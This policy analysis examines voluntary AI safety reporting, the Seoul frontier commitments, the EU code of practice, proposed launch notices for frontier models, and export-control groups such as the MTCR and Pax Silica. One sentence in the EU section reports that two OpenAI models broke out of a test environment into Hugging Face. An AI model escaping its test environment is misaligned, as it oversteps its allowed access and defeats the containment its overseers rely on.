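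In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, began to collect and publish reports on how organisations apply the code. Its first questionnaire had 39 questions. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution in Washington, examined the first 24 reports. The reports varied so much that a reader could hardly compare them. Anthropic's was ten pages long and Microsoft's sixty. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models.

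Many of the questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. For example, companies tended to confirm that they had a privacy policy but say little about what it required. Few reports gave error rates or test results, and most did not separate current practices from plans. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some companies under heavy public scrutiny gave less detail than others and linked to their policy pages instead. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings, which makes these criticisms more credible.

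The OECD publishes organisations' reports as it receives them, and nobody checks the answers. Organisations attest only that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD warns that taking part doesn't certify that they comply with the code.

The number of reports rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 by the end of November 2026. Of the 25 organisations that reported in the first year, 16 did so again. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, were late under rules that require a new report at least every twelve months. The 64 percent return rate is close to the two thirds of Hague Code subscribers that have filed annual declarations in good years.

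Pledges are a poor guide to which organisations will report. When the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in May, it listed more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a published report. Mistral, the leading French AI developer, was among those without one.

Wide membership has also brought in many organisations that matter little to frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all reported in 2026, but so did the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had none the year before. This is evidence that a government can raise participation by promoting a code at home. No Chinese company has reported, and only organisations from OECD countries and other countries that have joined the OECD's AI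 work may do so.

The new questionnaire has separate questions for model developers and for companies that only use AI, which should make the answers easier to compare. Its political support is less certain. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the texts G7 leaders adopted at Evian three weeks after the questionnaire's launch did not mention the Hiroshima process.

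### Summit declarations and the Seoul commitments

Twenty-nine countries and regions, including China and the United States, endorsed the declaration from the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi a year later.

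These texts can bring Washington and Beijing together, which no export-control group for chips could do. They have done so by requiring very little. Signatories have nothing to report, so nobody can measure whether they kept their word. The focus has also shifted. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the Paris summit emphasized the opportunities of AI instead of the risks of frontier models, which disappointed some civil society groups.

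Companies' promises at the same summits were more specific. At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Six months later, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its most capable models and at what point a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that point. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies were to publish their thresholds before the Paris summit. On paper this commitment is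 much deeper than the Hague Code's call for restraint, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a product.

Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An earlier METR list of those that had not published one includes Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and three Chinese companies, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published documents of other kinds. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had failed to meet at least one part of the promise by the deadline.

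The figure of twelve also overstates what the summit achieved, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Nine of the other 17 signatories (53 percent) later published one. Some of those nine might have done so without the summit, since the idea was already spreading among developers, but the Seoul summit probably set the deadline for at least some of them.

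### How researchers scored the promises

Two studies show why it matters whether researchers measure compliance or depth. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance with eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing, security and research into social risks. The researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents gave enough evidence.

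The sixteen companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies scored worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models, where they averaged 17 percent across three indicators and eleven scored zero.

A company that scored zero in this study showed no public evidence of keeping its promise, but it may still have kept it. Firms have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and some of the sixteen barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The low security score is therefore less alarming, but the commitments had a design flaw. The White House had created no way to check them, so neither it nor the public could tell whether a company was keeping its security measures secret or neglecting security.

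Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded what the twelve published Seoul frameworks commit each company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent.

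Aviation has had decades to develop its rules, so low scores against that standard are unsurprising, and it is fairer to compare the companies with each other. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The low scores therefore come partly from companies' unwillingness to promise what a competitor has already promised.

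The frameworks' wording explains much of the rest. Companies often write that they "may consider" a step, or will take it "as appropriate", even for decisions as serious as pausing development. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Several companies judge their own risk against their competitors', which would let the whole industry relax its standards together. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

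By the summer of 2026, companies were retreating from their most demanding promise, which was to pause development if their systems reached specified danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel of seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments of this kind. The panel graded nine developers on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while the American xAI, the Chinese DeepSeek and the French Mistral failed.

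The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI and chose reviewers who largely share its concern, so a different panel might have graded less harshly. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers add their own safety controls. But anyone can check the panel's claim about the pause pledges without relying on its grades, by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework.

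These scores do not establish whether the commitments made models safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks' effect as uncertain. No standard outside audit exists, and the report notes that outsiders have made few assessments of whether companies follow the frameworks.

### What an AI launch notice would contain

The Hague Code's most practical duty is to give notice before a launch, and none of the AI arrangements requires similar notice before training. Suppose an American developer plans to train a model with 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips as fast as the H100. At a third of full speed, the run would take about five weeks. Under a rule like the Hague Code's, the developer would send one notice before the run and another before the release.

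| Hague Code notice | Notice before training | Notice before release |
|---|---|---|
| Type of vehicle | General-purpose model, between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Name of the model and the run that produced it |
| Time window | Start in the first half of March, for about five weeks | Second half of July |
| Launch area | Data centre in Texas | Countries where it will be available |
| Direction of flight | Intended uses | Hosted service or open weights, with a summary of safety tests |

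The ranges protect commercial secrets, since a competitor could learn a lot from an exact figure. The last line of the release notice matters most to other governments. If a developer is about to publish model weights that help attackers find software flaws, banks and hospitals need time to prepare.

The notices could take two routes. Under the Hague Code's method, the developer would inform its own government, which would pass the notice on to other subscribers. This would probably need a domestic law, because a government's signature on a code does not oblige companies to report their training plans. Under the Hiroshima method, developers would file directly with an international body. A company could then take part even if its government refused to, but it could also stop at any time.

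As with chips, any threshold would soon go out of date. In July 2025 the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered all frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The cluster in this example would pass it in three and a half days. A compute threshold would also miss a model that a developer had made with little compute by distillation, so the rule on notice before release would have to cover models for which developers had given no notice before training.

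The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index are a reasonable first list of the developers such a system would reach. Five are American, three are Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) and one is French.

| Who sends notices | Developers covered | Share of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 9 | 100% |
| All except the Chinese companies | 6 | 67% |
| Those that signed at Seoul | 7 | 78% |
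| Those that had published a Seoul framework by December 2025 | 5 | 56% |
| Those that filed a Hiroshima report in 2026 | 3 | 33% |

The list leaves out Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. With Moonshot included, a system without China would cover six developers out of ten. But it would cover perhaps 90 percent of the world's AI compute, because China has only about a tenth, not counting the chips its companies rent abroad.

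Even 90 percent coverage would overstate how well the system works. American developers can correct a mistake in a hosted model after release, but the leading Chinese companies publish weights, and they cannot fix copies that others have already downloaded. Without those companies, the notices would cover most large training runs but miss many of the releases for which an early warning would be most useful.

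Chinese companies might agree to take part. Three signed the Seoul commitments, and METR cites a Carnegie Endowment article on a separate set of Chinese commitments that mirrors them. But none of the three had published a framework by December 2025, so a signature from a Chinese developer would not guarantee a notice. Mistral had also signed but not published a framework.

### Do codes only record what companies already do?

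Sceptics can make a good case that voluntary commitments mostly cover what companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work. These were the companies most likely to have been doing the work already. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether any company had changed its behaviour because of its promises, and they recommend that future commitments require companies to report this. The retreat from pause pledges fits the same explanation, since companies promised to stop at a danger level while it was far away and revised the promise as they came closer to it.

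Defenders of voluntary codes reply that reporting makes it easier to legislate later. A company that has written a safety framework has staff who understand it and documents that a regulator can ask for. Legislators can then require every company to do what the better ones do voluntarily. California did roughly this with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

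Under this method, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, which could explain the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticise. Competition may explain the weaker pledges just as well, and the published evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The European code is the best test of both arguments because it combines a voluntary signature with a binding law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the code, published in July 2025, sets out one way to fulfil them. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way. The European Commission checks mainly whether signatories follow the code, which reduces their paperwork and makes enforcement more predictable.

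The code asks for more than companies were doing. Developers of the most capable models must consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Henry Papadatos reports in AI Frontiers that no company's framework covered all four comprehensively when the code appeared. Signatories must also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, set measurable risk levels in advance, and bring in independent evaluators. Papadatos helped draft the code and works at SaferAI, the organisation behind the Stelling study, so he is sympathetic to it. But the study, which he co-wrote, supports his claim that company frameworks fell short, since all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

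Governance is another example. The code requires companies to assign four separate responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Most of the Seoul frameworks did not mention internal audit. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a long guide to this one commitment, because companies needed to know what it required. A voluntary code with no regulator can leave such questions open for years.

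The European code went beyond existing practice, mainly because it had a law behind it. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that many companies protested against the rules but signed rather than risk breaking the law or damaging their reputations. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists 26 early signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but Meta refused to sign.

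A company's signature is weak evidence of its conduct. In the July 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without having signed the European code. Mistral came last, although it had signed both the code and the Seoul commitments and had promised a report under the Hiroshima process.

Evidence from Europe gives less support to the claim that reporting habits come first and law follows. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before any developer published a safety framework, although lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later. Companies' existing documents did help the drafters of the code, which requires a framework and a model report that resemble the policies and "model cards" developers already published. But Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that the first Hiroshima reports emphasise EU legislation as a source of companies'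 approach to governance, so the habit of reporting in a voluntary scheme was partly a product of the law.

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but only €15 million for a well-funded start-up with hardly any sales. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks. The Hiroshima process has no equivalent to these requests.

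The law still misses the important stage before a model's release. The AI Act applies to models on the European market, as AI Frontiers explains, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without coming under the code. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A notice before training would at least tell governments that a new model was on its way.

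## Who is let in, and designs that combine both forms

Every developer that joins a notice system adds to what governments know. A group that refuses to sell chips has to choose its members more carefully. A newcomer may bring more supply under control, but it also gains a veto, sees confidential reports of refusals, and may want to use the group for its own ends.

The effect of a veto depends on who holds it. Suppose each member of a consensus group has a 5 percent chance of blocking any change to the control list, independently of the others. A group of four would pass 81 percent of changes, a group of seven 70 percent, and a group of 35 only 17 percent. If the group of four admitted a single government that blocks half of all changes, its pass rate would fall from 81 to 41 percent, a much bigger drop than three more friendly members would cause. Real allies often object to the same changes,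 so 17 percent is probably too low for a large group of allies.

Letting the group of seven pass a change over one objection would raise the share of changes that succeed to 96 percent, but a political commitment can't force an outvoted government to refuse a sale. If that government were the Netherlands, the group would lose control of nearly the whole lithography market.

### Two applicants to the MTCR

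The MTCR's partners decide on admission without a set formula. They consider whether a state would strengthen non-proliferation, has kept its commitments over time, and enforces its export laws. All partners must agree, so any one of them can block an applicant for any reason.

China made several promises about missiles before it applied to join the MTCR in 2004. In the early 1990s, under American sanctions, it told Washington that it would observe the MTCR guidelines. In 1994 it promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles above the 500 kg and 300 km threshold, and in 2000 it promised not to help any country build missiles for nuclear weapons. It published its own control list in 2002. The partners did not accept its application, mainly because the United States and others doubted that Beijing controlled its own companies.

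Later allegations that Chinese graphite vanes were reaching Iran suggest the doubts were reasonable. But the refusal also left the partners without a regular meeting at which to press Beijing about a particular shipment. When China later began to export large drones, it did not have to explain the sales to them.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates exports of nuclear goods, made the opposite choice in the same year and admitted China. China then built more reactors for Pakistan, although the group's rules barred new sales of that kind, and argued that an older agreement covered them. Since 2016 it has also blocked India's application to the group. Neither choice solved the problem, since China had fewer obligations outside the MTCR and, as a member of the nuclear group, reinterpreted a rule and kept out a rival.

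India's application to the MTCR stalled in 2015 because Italy withheld its consent while Indian authorities were prosecuting two Italian marines for shooting two fishermen in 2012. The second marine returned to Italy at the end of May 2016. India subscribed to the Hague Code days later and became an MTCR partner before the end of June. The timing suggests that the prospect of joining the small group gave India a reason to accept the wide code, which it had declined to join for thirteen years.

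It is less clear what the group gained. India had already aligned its export rules with the Annex, and it kept its nuclear missiles, although Washington had pressed most earlier entrants to give up theirs. Its entry also loosened one limit. India and Russia jointly make the BrahMos cruise missile, and had kept its range just under 300 km because Russia was a member and India was not. A few months after India joined, they agreed to extend the range. Membership gives no country a right to buy, but in practice it made a transfer between two members easier to justify.

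### Following the rules without a seat

A state that adheres without joining promises in writing to apply the Guidelines and the Annex, including later changes. The partners brief it on their decisions. The group gains another state that enforces its list but cannot veto its decisions. Nine members of the European Union are not MTCR partners, but EU law obliges them to control the same goods.

Adherence would suit countries that host AI data centres. Malaysia makes no frontier AI chips, so its vote on a chip threshold would add little, but its customs officers and its rules for cloud companies matter a great deal. The drawback is that adherents accept changes they had no part in making. Estonia can accept this because it has a say in the EU's common list. Malaysia has no similar way to influence the rules, so it would be promising to follow whatever the suppliers agreed on next.

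### A partner that invades another partner

Russia held the MTCR's rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine, another partner, in February 2022. The regime has no procedure for suspending or expelling a partner, and Russia would be very unlikely to consent to one. Both countries remain partners.

Russia's membership has some value to the other members, because Moscow still has the Annex in its export law and can't weaken the common list without its opponents' consent. But Russia now buys missiles from North Korea and drones from Iran, and it can block any tightening of the rules on either. Its membership also hurts the exchange of information about refused exports, because a government that suspects Moscow of passing on names has good reason to report less, though nobody outside the group can measure how much less.

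The founders of an AI group could avoid this problem by writing an exit rule before any member has a reason to oppose it. For example, the rule could let the other members unanimously suspend one member's access to refusal reports, or make each membership lapse every five years unless the others renew it. The second option is probably easier to use, because the others could remove a member without taking any action.

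### What Pax Silica is

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched on 12 December 2025, is the closest thing to a supplier group for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration that day: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, counted 24 members in June 2026, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). By the end of November it had 26 countries and the European Union. Canada and Taiwan take part as observers.

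The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and general. Its signatories share a vision of economic partnership, want fewer "excessive dependencies", and see a need to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. They will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The text contains no list of goods, duty to consult or reporting requirement. Tao (2026) reports in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that the European Commission confirmed the declaration is not legally binding.

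On 15 November 2026, at a retreat in San Francisco, ten members (the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) signed a longer text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration identifies two kinds of assets to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, know-how and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems.

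The signatories also proposed five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the use of advanced AI in industry, cooperation on supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of the technology itself. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes, and the ten countries have no common control list.

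*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign later that week. EU governments had not authorised the Commission to negotiate until 11 November, and it had no mandate to sign in time for the ceremony. By early December there was no public evidence that any of the four had signed. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still reported ten signatories on 25 November.

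European governments had objected to the wording. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) describes worries about vague definitions and about the EU's freedom to make its own rules. According to Guancha, some member states wanted objective criteria for what counts as a sensitive technology, because a loose definition would give Washington more room to demand new restrictions. The two sides also disagreed about the word "superintelligence", which is not a term in EU law. A footnote in the final text defines it, for some participants, as simply artificial intelligence.

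### Supplier regime, code or neither

Pax Silica is not yet a supplier regime, though news reports have sometimes treated it as one. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026), published before the EU joined, described it as an initiative to coordinate export controls and joint investment in advanced chips. Some members may hope it will become a supplier regime, but so far nothing in its texts would stop a Japanese company from selling a machine that Washington had refused to supply. The members haven't agreed on a threshold, and they don't report refusals to one another.

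Pax Silica isn't much like the Hague Code either. Its members join by arrangement with the United States, whereas any state may subscribe to the Code. Pax Silica members also owe one another no reports. Helberg told IANS that the coalition would grow "in a way that we think makes sense for the group".

Pax Silica is closer to an economic club whose members expect investment, contracts and good relations with Washington. The MTCR itself never offered such private benefits, which could support a supplier regime later but are small so far. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or officials had spent. The full $250 million is about a tenth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter.

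A larger benefit may come from another American programme. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes plans for an inventory of complete AI packages that American-led groups of companies would sell abroad. If Washington reserved the best terms for countries that matched its controls, membership would bring a commercial advantage. GPPi also calls the American use of export controls "somewhat erratic", so a buyer might doubt that the terms would last.

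The membership also fits the supply chain poorly. Seven governments could together control chips and the machines that stack them. Five of them belong to Pax Silica, Taiwan is only an observer, and Austria is not a member. Only three of the seven, the United States, Japan and South Korea, have signed the San Francisco Declaration. Those three could control nearly all high-bandwidth memory and American chip design, but not ASML's lithography machines or TSMC's factories. Members such as Paraguay and El Salvador supply almost nothing at any of these layers.

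Membership hasn't protected a country from American rules either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Four days later the new American rule on rented compute took effect, with Singapore on its list of five countries that need a licence for advanced chips. In an MTCR-style group, members could at least have raised the matter before the rule came out. Omran Sharaf, a UAE foreign ministry official, asked for something like this in July. He told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that trusted partners should help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

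### The charge of an exclusive circle

China's objection is about who has the right to make rules. A foreign ministry spokesman said on 16 November that AI is the common wealth of humanity, and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles or divide by ideology. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, also argues that shutting China out will raise costs, slow innovation and lose the excluding countries' companies a market. China has promoted a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both, so the division is less complete than either side's rhetoric suggests.

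Supporters of Pax Silica can answer that no country has a duty to sell, and that suppliers do not need a buyer's permission to refuse a dangerous order. Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges states to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction. China also restricts exports of technology it considers sensitive, as its October draft on AI shows, without asking foreign customers to help decide what to restrict.

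That answer works for a country's own goods, but American rules also cover some goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government decides whether a Taiwanese factory may sell to a Brazilian buyer, though neither Taiwan nor Brazil helped write the rule. A refusal has a weaker claim to legitimacy when it binds another country's companies. A group in which Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea had agreed to the same refusals would have a much better answer to China than the present arrangement.

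The allies worry about becoming dependent on the United States. French critics have called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites. Ding Chun of Fudan University told Global Times that Europe could face American legal constraints on its chips and AI equipment, and pressure to buy American products. The worry became concrete in June, when the order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models just as Brussels was preparing to join, as Euronews (2026) reported.

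The EU signed anyway about two weeks later. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists the reasons as stronger supply chains, better coordination among allies and new business for European companies. Ding also overlooks that American export rules already apply to European companies that use American technology, whether or not their governments have joined any group. A better European complaint is that joining has not yet given Europe a say in those rules.

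Poorer states have even less influence. No African country belongs to Pax Silica, whereas 42 African states had subscribed to the Hague Code by 2023. African states will nevertheless use AI, host data centres and suffer from AI-assisted crime. Excluding them from a narrow export-control group is defensible, because they can still buy chips and use models, and a body for coordinating chipmakers does not need members without a chip industry. But those reasons don't justify letting the same group decide what counts as safe AI for everybody.

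Poorer countries can still face disputes after they join. The Philippines joined in April, and its government plans an industrial hub of about 1,600 hectares for the initiative at New Clark City. The head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said Washington had asked for American law to apply there and Manila had refused. Helberg said his remarks had been about legal certainty for investors. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against the project around the time of the signing.

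### Whether exclusion speeds up rival supply

The refusals might lead China to build its own chips faster, and countries outside the American circle might then buy them. Refusing a country membership of Pax Silica does not by itself deny it chips, and Singapore faced a licence requirement even as a member. Any shift in demand towards Huawei would therefore come from the export rules, which would have the same effect without the club.

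Huawei can't serve many of these buyers yet. If it exported a tenth of its expected 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents, those 88,000 would not be enough for two countries at the national cap in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, about 50,000 H100s each. On Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, a tenth of Huawei's 2030 output would be 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 24 to 36 countries at the same cap. A typical order would be larger by then, so Huawei could supply fewer countries than that, but it would be a real alternative.

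Chinese models are already an alternative to American ones. A government that distrusts American services can download Kimi K3.1 Pro now and run it on a few dozen chips. Strictly limiting access to models therefore pushes customers to a rival immediately, while strictly limiting access to chips may take until the end of the decade to do so. The suppliers have a few years to offer the countries in between terms good enough to keep them.

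### Four ways to put the pieces together

Several writers have proposed more complete arrangements. Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on institutions for frontier AI proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty that gives access to chips in return for safety regulation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes strict tracking of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, discusses an international registry of AI chips, which could grow into a global compute regime. A fourth design would follow the MTCR's history, with a small supplier group that drafts a wide code and then opens it to everyone.

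| Design | Who joins | What they gain | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Any state that regulates frontier AI | Permission to import advanced chips | An international agency that certifies national regulators |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chip suppliers and their trusted customers | Fewer chips in the hands of terrorists and rogue states | Export officials, helped by the chips themselves |
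| Global compute regime | In principle every state, and at least the United States and China | Assurance that rivals obey the same limits | A registry and inspectors |
| Supplier group with a wide code | A few suppliers, plus any state that subscribes to the code | Suppliers keep control, subscribers get chips more easily | Suppliers check goods, subscribers check one another's reports |

Belfield takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as his model. Each country would pass its own rules for developers of frontier models. An International AI Agency would inspect the national regulators and certify those that met a common standard, and suppliers would not export advanced chips to a country without a certificate. This gives poorer states a clear bargain and a published standard to meet, neither of which Pax Silica offers. The agency would also not need the huge staff required to inspect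 every company.

The agreement could fail if suppliers certified their friends and refused their rivals, or if a refused state could turn to Huawei. The United States would also be an awkward member, because its reviews of new models were voluntary in June 2026 and it imports many of its AI chips from Taiwan. Under a strict reading of the rule, Taiwan would have to stop supplying American companies until Congress passed a frontier AI law. No Taiwanese government would do that, so other members would see that the United States, the strongest member, was effectively exempt.

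*Superintelligence Strategy* depends less on agreement. It calls for governments to track every high-end AI chip, much as they track nuclear material, and for chips to have built-in features that confirm their location or disable them if they go missing. These measures mainly target terrorists and rogue states. For rivalry among great powers, the paper relies on deterrence, since each could threaten to sabotage another's attempt to dominate through AI. China would not have to join a common group, but it has its own reasons to keep chips away from terrorists and could run parallel controls.

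The weakness is that a small attacker needs few chips. Thirteen H100s can run a large open-weight model, far below any threshold meant for training clusters. Tracking millions of chips closely enough to catch every set this small would be very expensive, and on the timetable Ansari cites, chips with the necessary features would not be common until the 2030s.

A global compute regime would record each chip from the factory to the scrapyard, and members could then agree on limits to the computing power that any developer may use. Such a registry would be easier to start than to complete. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so their records would cover most of it. The rest includes smuggled chips, whose holders have good reason not to register them, and Huawei's production, which only China could report. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that governing compute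 can threaten privacy and concentrate power. A body able to switch off data centres would be valuable to any government that could control it.

This is also the only one of the four that would constrain the suppliers' own developers. A limit that applied to both the United States and China would answer the complaint about a cartel, but each would have to believe the other's figures. They have not yet agreed even to give notice of training runs.

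### A small group that sponsors a wide code

The fourth design needs the least new trust, and its parts already exist in rough form. The small group would be the four to seven governments with power over chips and chipmaking machines. For the wide code, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory tests of frontier models and perhaps an international oversight body. In November the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) set out a shared responsibility for advanced AI and accepted that no state, company or organisation can manage all the risks alone. Both are still calls for action, and neither has a system of notices like the Hague Code's.

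The MTCR partners never connected their two arrangements, so subscribing to the Hague Code does not make it easier to get missile technology. This is one reason the Code requires so little. An AI version could connect them, so that a country's subscription would make it easier for, say, a data-centre company in Kenya to buy 20,000 B200 chips, roughly the national cap under the Diffusion Rule.

1. Kenya subscribes to the code. It passes a law that requires cloud companies to check their customers and report large training runs, and it sends the other subscribers a yearly declaration and advance notices.
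2. Technical staff from the supplier group confirm that the law exists and that the reports arrive. They do not judge Kenya's politics or its other trade partners.
3. The suppliers then presume approval for Kenyan buyers unless one of them has specific evidence against a particular company. The chips answer periodic location checks.
4. If chips disappear or the reports stop, the presumption lapses for new orders. Kenya keeps what it has, but AI chips go out of date within a few years, so losing access to new ones would soon be costly.

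Kenya would gain a predictable route to chips but no vote on the control list, so the group would gain a reporting partner without giving another state a veto. China could also subscribe to the code and exchange notices while the suppliers continued refusing to supply its military and its largest developers. States that found the suppliers' list unfair would at least have a forum for complaints and a published standard to hold the suppliers to.

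The wider group of states weakened the MTCR partners' draft of the Hague Code. An AI code could lose its reporting duties in the same way, and the suppliers would then be granting easier access in return for very little. They could protect themselves by setting the conditions for access in their own rules and letting the wider group negotiate only the notices and declarations. Subscribers would see those conditions as dictated by the suppliers, though many might accept them if they were clear and the suppliers kept to them.

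The hardest part for the United States would be keeping to these terms. A presumption of approval is a promise to sell, which the MTCR's founders deliberately avoided making. The American government has published chip rules and withdrawn them, licensed H200 sales to China while asking allies to hold back, and cut off access to two models with ninety minutes' notice. A Kenyan minister asked to pass an unpopular surveillance law in exchange for American chips would want to know whether the deal would still hold after the next US election. One partial remedy is to let any member of the supplier group issue the licence, so that South Korea or the Netherlands could still keep the agreement if the United States changed its policy. For chips under the foreign direct product rule, that would require the United States to give up some of its power over its partners' sales.
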